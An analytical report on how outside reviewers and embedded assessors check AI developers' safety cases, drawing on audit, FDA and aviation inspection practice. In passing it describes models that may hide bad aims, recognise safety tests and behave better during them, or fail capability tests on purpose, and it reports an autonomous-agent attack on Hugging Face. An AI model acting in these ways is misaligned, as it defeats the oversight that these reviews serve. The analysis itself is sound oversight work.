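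In 2026 METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, dated three weeks apart. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that several supporting claims needed more analysis and experiments. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later version.

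A different problem arose with Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It asked for improvements, including better surveys of Anthropic's staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, even after accounting for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Similarly, an auditor's opinion may still be right when an inspection finds a Part I.A deficiency.

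*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. A right of veto could still make reviewers more cautious in ways that the published text doesn't show.

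In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had much greater access this time and could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement much as investors trust an auditor's opinion.

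Anthropic's reports have changed since METR's first review. In 2025 METR recommended testing how well the monitoring systems worked and argued that models might recognise safety tests more often than Anthropic claimed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on evaluations of its automated monitoring and lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Only the first of these changes required testing. Anthropic may have made both for reasons unrelated to METR.

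### Findings that need new tests

Barrett and colleagues listed 20 defeaters, and METR's first review ended with 12 issues. The table sorts these 32 findings by what a developer would need to do to answer them. "Text" covers findings that a developer could answer by defining a term, narrowing a claim or giving a better argument from what it already knows. "Tests or data" covers findings that a developer could answer only by running experiments or collecting evidence, for example about how well its oversight works. The counts leave out METR's 2026 reviews.

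| | Text | Either | Tests or data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues on DeepMind | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| METR on Anthropic, 2025 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Both | 15 | 8 | 9 | 32 |

For example, DeepMind could answer the complaint that its top claim was too broad by adding the words "through scheming". It would need new tests to answer the complaint that it had compared the model with very few people. The complaint that DeepMind tested the language model and not the whole system is in the middle column because the reviewers would accept either wider tests or a narrower claim. Some placements are debatable, since a better argument may satisfy one reviewer and not another.

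A developer could therefore clear up to 23 of the 32 findings, or 72%, without running a test. The other nine needed new tests, and they include two of METR's three significant issues but only one of its nine minor ones. The two significant issues were that Opus 4 might hide bad aims without writing them down, and that it might recognise safety tests and behave better during them. In a count of resolved findings, either one would carry the same weight as the complaint that Anthropic had not said which evidence mattered most.

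DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of the 20 defeaters in its own paper. Only two of those ten could be answered with text alone, compared with six of the ten that the reviewers added. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because outsiders with only a published paper are well placed to notice loose wording, while the people who ran the tests know what the tests left out. Outsiders with more access can find other kinds of problems. In March 2026, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems found several new vulnerabilities.

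Revising the text of a safety case can still improve safety. If DeepMind narrowed its claim to models without long-term memory, a team that wanted to add memory would know that the case no longer applied. That would help only if someone at the company had to check the case before approving the change.

### Where evidence from other industries applies

Reviews of AI safety cases most resemble audit inspections in that reviewers see only part of the work. Barrett and colleagues saw even less than a PCAOB inspector, who can read the work papers and question the team. A developer therefore has an incentive to improve the document, like the auditor who could fill gaps with memos. The incentive is weaker for developers because these reviewers could not impose a penalty. It would grow if a bad review could delay a release or drive away customers.

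A critical review may also discourage openness. Barrett and colleagues could examine DeepMind's case because the company had published it, and they called it unusually explicit about its reasoning and weaknesses. They worried that their criticism might make developers less willing to publish. PCAOB inspectors don't have this problem because audit firms can't avoid inspection by keeping their work papers private.

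The evidence about staff with little context applies less well to people who write AI safety cases, because they often ran the tests themselves. It may apply more to reviewers, since some of Barrett's team had never worked on a safety case before. It could also become relevant to the writing if companies handed that work to a compliance department or to an AI model that produces fluent arguments on request.

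In studies of medical device plants, recall risk rose when the same FDA investigator made consecutive visits, which suggests changing the reviewer from time to time. METR has reviewed Anthropic five times in about a year, and Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes worked on both the March and October 2026 reviews. Anthropic could learn what METR looks for. But METR shows no obvious sign of growing more lenient, since its May and November reviews were more critical than its first. Familiarity also helped METR, which used confidential information from an earlier review when it wrote its May review. Few other organisations could replace METR at short notice.

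The comparison is weaker on standards. An audit inspector can point to a rule that the auditor broke, but Barrett and colleagues had to borrow their expectations from cars, aircraft and other industries, and DeepMind had never agreed to meet them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly check. Developers also set many of their own limits. Anthropic's August report includes an updated threshold for automated AI research, whereas an audit firm can't revise the PCAOB's standards.

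AI safety cases also lack a long record of outcomes. Researchers can compare inspection findings with thousands of restatements or recalls, but they have no set of AI catastrophes to check safety cases against. Records of smaller incidents could help fill the gap. METR asked Anthropic to put more effort into recording these incidents and sharing them with reviewers, because a company's report that it found no concerning incidents is weak evidence if it didn't look hard. Here, more documentation would improve what everyone knows about the work.

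Outside testing can partly substitute for a record of outcomes, as it does with drugs. But a good result from an independent laboratory is weaker evidence about a model than about a tablet, because a model may behave differently if it detects a test, while a tablet's dose stays the same.

Finally, AI models change much faster than the systems that aviation regulators inspect. An airline may fly the same aircraft for decades, so a repair can prevent accidents for years. A finding about one AI model has lasting value only if it changes how the developer trains, tests or monitors the next one. Anthropic's discovery about pressure on written reasoning could lead to such a change, unlike an improvement to a paragraph about Opus 4.

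### Does writing a case improve the authors' thinking?

Supporters of safety cases believe that writing one forces people to state their assumptions. DeepMind's case gives this view some support, since it lists ten serious objections to its own argument. Without the case, an outsider would have found it much harder to see that the conclusion depended on a comparison between AI models and human employees. Barrett and colleagues think a case can build understanding of the risks if the company has a culture of using it for that purpose.

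Critics reply that people who write safety cases start from the conclusion and collect support for it. Haddon-Cave had this fear when he proposed the name "risk cases". DeepMind listed objections to its case but still expected it to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. Writing Anthropic's report also did not expose the company's mistake about written reasoning, which remained until METR asked for details.

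Barrett and colleagues tried to counter this bias by setting out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. That approach is good at exposing gaps, but it starts from a conclusion, so a reviewer may give strong evidence too little credit. METR instead graded each of Anthropic's main claims on its reasoning, its evidence and whether METR agreed with it, which made it easier to say that a conclusion was right but badly supported.

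A company can also commit to predictions and thresholds before it knows the results. METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about how its models will perform, and Barrett and colleagues want developers to say what evidence would overturn their conclusion. Before testing its next model, DeepMind could have written down which scores would make it withdraw its claim that the model could not scheme. It then could not have quietly moved the threshold after a bad result.

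## How inspections of AI companies could be arranged

Reviewers of written safety cases mostly work from what the developer chooses to send them. In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies agreed to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access similar to an employee's. An assessor who doubts a test result may be able to look up the raw records or question the engineer who ran the test. Companies still grant most of this access voluntarily, on terms they negotiate with each evaluator. The terms are new and vary widely, so companies and governments can still adopt practices that worked in auditing, drug manufacturing and aviation.

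### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which tests models for deception, cites an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final model could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

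On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but it cannot veto their reports, a point Boero emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

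A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the scope of each assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
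| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and later OpenAI's monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
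| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

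Limits on whom assessors can talk to could matter a great deal. Aircraft technicians told researchers about departures from the manual that did not show on the signed task cards, and they might have said less if their employer had chosen who could speak. An AI company could protect its legitimate secrets by restricting what assessors publish, while still letting them talk to anyone at the company.

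### What the law lets inspectors demand

The European Union has unusually strong legal powers over developers of general-purpose AI models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission needs to investigate a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As enacted, the Act let the Commission start using these powers in August 2026. The powers are more like a PCAOB inspector's right to see work papers than an FDA investigator's right to walk through a plant.

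American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Neither law sets up routine inspections like the PCAOB's.

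Other access depends on the company's consent. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company can still decline a particular review. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Audit firms do not have the power to dismiss their inspectors.

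Revocable access can still produce useful findings, as METR's reviews have. But when a finding would cost the company a lot of money, an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften it. A legal right of access would remove that reason, though it would not provide evaluators with the skills to do the inspections.

### Proposals for a permanent system

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check the safety and security claims of leading developers. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its use of unreleased models. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's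 statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their conclusions. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

The proposal addresses several problems that inspectors met in other industries. An audit's conclusion would expire automatically when one of its key assumptions stopped being true. Standard terms would prevent companies from seeking out a favourable auditor, and a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The PCAOB's record suggests that such a body would reduce that danger but not remove it, since PCAOB inspections have led audit firms to do more testing and documentation. Contributors to the paper include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work if companies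 adopted the proposal.

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) discusses a narrower idea, in which an outside party would check whether a company follows its own published safety framework. This gives the reviewer a definite standard, which the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case lacked. But a company can write a framework that is easy to follow, and perfect compliance would then be weak evidence that its models are safe.

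In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein and colleagues drew on nine audit regimes in other industries to consider who should audit AI companies. They recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical audits, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could check governance and security, and test models from the outside. Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public staff. Staffing at that level would be hard, because the FDA and the FAA already have trouble keeping inspectors.

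### Notice and selection

Surprise visits matter little when assessors already work in an AI company's offices, but the company may still not know which records they will ask for. FDA investigators who arrived at Ranbaxy's plant a day early found workers forging documents for the inspection. An AI company could similarly alter its test results if it knew a week ahead which ones an assessor would examine.

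Transluce has to ask OpenAI for any access beyond the agreed list, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Each request therefore gives OpenAI some notice, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. A company could instead agree in advance to let assessors open a class of records at any time, such as the logs of every dangerous-capability test. Software can time-stamp those logs and block later edits, which would make backdating much harder than it is on paper. It is uncertain whether AI developers would work differently under such a rule, and FDA has not yet reported whether, in its own comparison, inspectors found more problems on unannounced visits than on announced ones.

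The factory trials support choosing what to examine by risk. METR's first assessment at OpenAI does this by starting with the largest reinforcement learning run. But if assessors always examined the largest run, staff could be careful only with that one, much as experienced auditors moved planned hours to the account that inspectors were likely to check.

Choosing some of the work to inspect at random would help, and computer records make this easier than in a drug plant. Suppose a company has 40 training runs a year and assessors study the five riskiest in depth. If they also study two of the other 35 in depth, chosen at random, each of the 35 has a 6% chance of selection. If they instead choose ten at random for a short check of the logs, the chance rises to 29%. The second plan would probably deter careless work better, as long as a short check can detect it.

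### Knowledge of the company and familiarity with its staff

METR's recent assessment of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research shows why assessors need time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Even then, METR reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. A newcomer working from a checklist would have been unlikely to be able to choose between them.

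But the longer assessors stay, the more they have in common with the people they assess. Gyges argues that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's socially to count as independent by the standards of accounting, where having lived with or dated someone at the client would generally be a conflict of interest. Assessors also have a reason to be agreeable if they hope the company will hire them or buy their firm. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

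Recall risk at medical device plants rose when the same investigator made consecutive visits. The problem might be worse with a resident assessor at an AI company, whose stay is like one very long visit. However, the device plants could learn what an investigator looked for and prepare. Preparing is harder when an assessor can read any log on any day, so the comparison may exaggerate the danger.

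Staggered terms would keep some of the knowledge while limiting the familiarity. If a team of six replaces two people every six months, each person serves for 18 months. The newcomers can ask why everybody accepts a particular test, and the others can tell them where the records are. A company could also have a second organisation repeat part of the work every year without seeing the first one's conclusions.

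Both measures need more qualified people than seem to be available, since METR is already working at both companies. OpenAI's protocols and the proposal by Brundage and colleagues both include cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an assessor and a company it assesses. These would make the shortage worse at first, because many people with the right experience have recently worked at an AI company. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI avoids most of the familiarity problem, but Transluce's staff may have to leave soon after learning how the company works.

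### What the public gets to read

Confidential access can reveal a gap between what a company publishes and what it believes. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader could easily have assumed that the factor was well below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

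METR could report this, but not most of the evidence behind its wider conclusions. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the complete report, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December. She wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that these concerns justified not publishing the report, but did not justify keeping it from the committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

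Byrne's distinction is a good one because some evidence about AI training would help competitors if published, but a public body could read it under strict rules and tell everyone else whether it supports the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues likewise propose sharing full reports with boards and, in some cases, regulators. OpenAI has agreed to a version of this, in which Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But that committee is part of the OpenAI organisation, so it can't reassure people who distrust the organisation as a whole.

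Cotra also supports publication because she thinks the field can't develop safety standards if it relies on evaluators' opaque judgement, since other researchers can't examine the reasoning and improve on it. On this view, the rest of the field learns very little from a secret assessment, even if it is sound and helps with one decision.

Publishing everything also has drawbacks. Like an audit firm that fears published deficiencies, an AI company might put more effort into persuading assessors to drop findings than into fixing the problems. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, which limits one form of that pressure. But Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models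 that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about.

A useful compromise would be to publish each finding in general terms, along with how the company answered it. Readers would learn more from "closed with a new test" or "closed with new wording" than from a total number of findings, and these descriptions wouldn't reveal how to train a model.

### Reading the file or repeating the test

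For its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. The existing documents deserve more trust because they are usually the hardest for a company to shape, since the people who wrote them did not know what METR would ask. Written answers, like the memos that auditors prepare after a finding, may be accurate, but the people who wrote them had time to choose their words.

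Careful reading can catch errors. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also doubted that the survey revealed much about the overall risk, since the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Fixing that second problem would have required a better survey rather than more reading.

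The same limit applies to tests of dangerous capabilities, because a file can show what a model did under the conditions its testers chose but not what it would have done under better conditions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

### A test that made too little effort

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out what a model can do, for example by giving it more attempts, better tools or extra training. Too little elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Outside evaluators can also do too little of it. In 2025, METR had limited time to test two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, and expected that more elicitation would have raised their scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

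Suppose a company tests whether its model can carry out parts of a cyberattack. The test has 50 tasks, and the company has promised stronger safeguards if the model can solve 40% of them. Engineers give the model one attempt at each task with basic tools, and it solves 12, or 24%. An inspector finds that this was too little effort, because a real attacker would try repeatedly and build better tools. These numbers are invented.

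The company could close the finding by revising its procedure to require ten attempts per task in future. Drafting the revision would take 16 hours, reviewing it eight, and filing it six, and 20 testers would each spend an hour on training. These 50 hours of work would not teach anyone anything new about the model.

Alternatively, an engineer could run the old test again with ten attempts per task, which might take ten hours of staff time plus the cost of computing. The result depends on why the model failed. Suppose it solves ten of the tasks 90% of the time, another 15 tasks 20% of the time and the last 25 never. With one attempt each, it solves 9 + 3 = 12 tasks on average, which matches the original score. With ten attempts, it almost certainly solves all ten of the easy tasks. Its chance of solving each of the 15 harder ones at least once is

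1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

so it solves about 13.4 of those. The total is 23.4 tasks, or 47%, well above the company's threshold.

A fuller repeat of the tests would also give the model better tools. Two engineers might spend 80 hours each building them, and colleagues might spend another 80 hours running the tests, reading the transcripts and writing up the results.

| Response | Staff hours | Score the company now has | What it learns about this model |
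|---|---|---|---|
| Revised procedure only | 50 | 24% | Nothing |
| Ten attempts, same tools | 10 | 47% | The model passes the threshold |
| Ten attempts, better tools | 240 | Probably 47% or more | How much further it can go |

The quick repeat looks like a good use of time here because extra attempts alone were enough to pass the threshold. If the model had needed better tools to pass it, the company would have needed the 240 hours to find out. A low score on the quick repeat would also have made the original conclusion much more credible. The 47% is the relevant figure only if an attacker could tell which of the ten attempts had worked. Neither repeat would help much if the model were failing on purpose.

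The revised procedure is still worth having, because if the company tests four new models a year, one good rule could improve all four tests, while repeating a test corrects only that one. The inspector should therefore ask for both the new procedure and a repeat test, and close the finding only after the new procedure has produced a result. A list of closed findings, though, would not show whether the company had spent 50 hours or 240 on its response.

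### Who has to answer a finding

The engineers who ran the test know best why they allowed only one attempt. They may have lacked time or computing power, or not realized that more attempts would matter, and each cause needs a different correction. A compliance officer who writes the answer without asking them will probably have to guess the cause. But the engineers usually can't delay a release or hire more testers, so an answer they write alone may promise something they can't deliver.

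An AI company could borrow the approach in FDA's draft guidance by having an engineer explain what happened and having the correction signed by an executive who can stop a release. An assessor could know both names without publishing them, which would spare individuals the public criticism that worried Barrett and colleagues.

The current arrangements cover disputes in more detail than corrections. Transluce can take a disagreement over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's committee. The published terms set no deadline for OpenAI to answer a finding and give Transluce no power to require a new test. These gaps are understandable in a six-week pilot, but a permanent system would need someone outside the company who could refuse to close a finding.

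### AI systems as writers and reviewers of the records

AI companies have easy access to systems that can draft a procedure, a root cause analysis or a reply to an inspector within minutes. No study appears to have measured how this affects the way companies respond to inspection findings, so what follows is mostly conjecture.

In the earlier example of an auditor with 100 hours, each memo in her file took two hours, and a high penalty for gaps cut her testing from 60 hours to 50. If an AI system cut the time per memo to half an hour, she could write all 25 memos in 12.5 of her 40 recording hours and would test for 60 hours whatever the penalty. The 27.5 hours she saved would be more than enough for the five tests she still skips, which would take 15 hours, but the inspector's penalty would give her no reason to do them because her file would already be complete. Complete files would also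 become worthless as evidence, since everyone would have one.

An AI system may have more context than a clerk or much less. A system that ran the capability test could attach every attempt and result, but one that receives only the finding and last year's reply will produce confident text about work it has no record of. The safest records would be logs that ordinary software saves automatically during the test and that neither the model nor anyone else can reword afterwards.

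Inspectors will want AI systems too, because people can't read millions of lines of logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise information too sensitive for auditors to see directly, and favour automated monitoring for the parts of a system that change quickly. A model would probably be good at noticing that a missing survey answer had become a "no", but it is less clear whether it could judge the quality of a safety argument.

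The closest evidence on that question comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs labelled by experts, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. The best model got about 55 pairs right, and random guessing would get 46 on average. One model guessing at random would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the best of several would do so more often.

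Newer models have not clearly done better. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a rerun that November in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, modest differences between models may be luck, but the results give no reason to let a model decide alone whether a company's plan deserves approval. The human figure is also a reason for caution about relying on a single expert reviewer, who would often disagree with the labels.

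Models may be much better at checking whether a company did what it promised than at choosing between research proposals. They may also fail in a way that people don't, because a company that can run the reviewing model can rewrite a reply until the model approves, without changing anything else. An inspector could make this harder by keeping the model and its instructions secret, or by giving the model raw logs instead of the company's account of them.

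Before relying on a model as a reviewer, a regulator could plant known errors in real files, as Carrasco did in her experiment with accounting students. Some should be clerical, such as a wrong total, and others should concern the work itself, such as a capability test with too few attempts. If the reviewer caught nearly all the wrong totals but few of the weak tests, inspectors could let it check the arithmetic and check the tests themselves.
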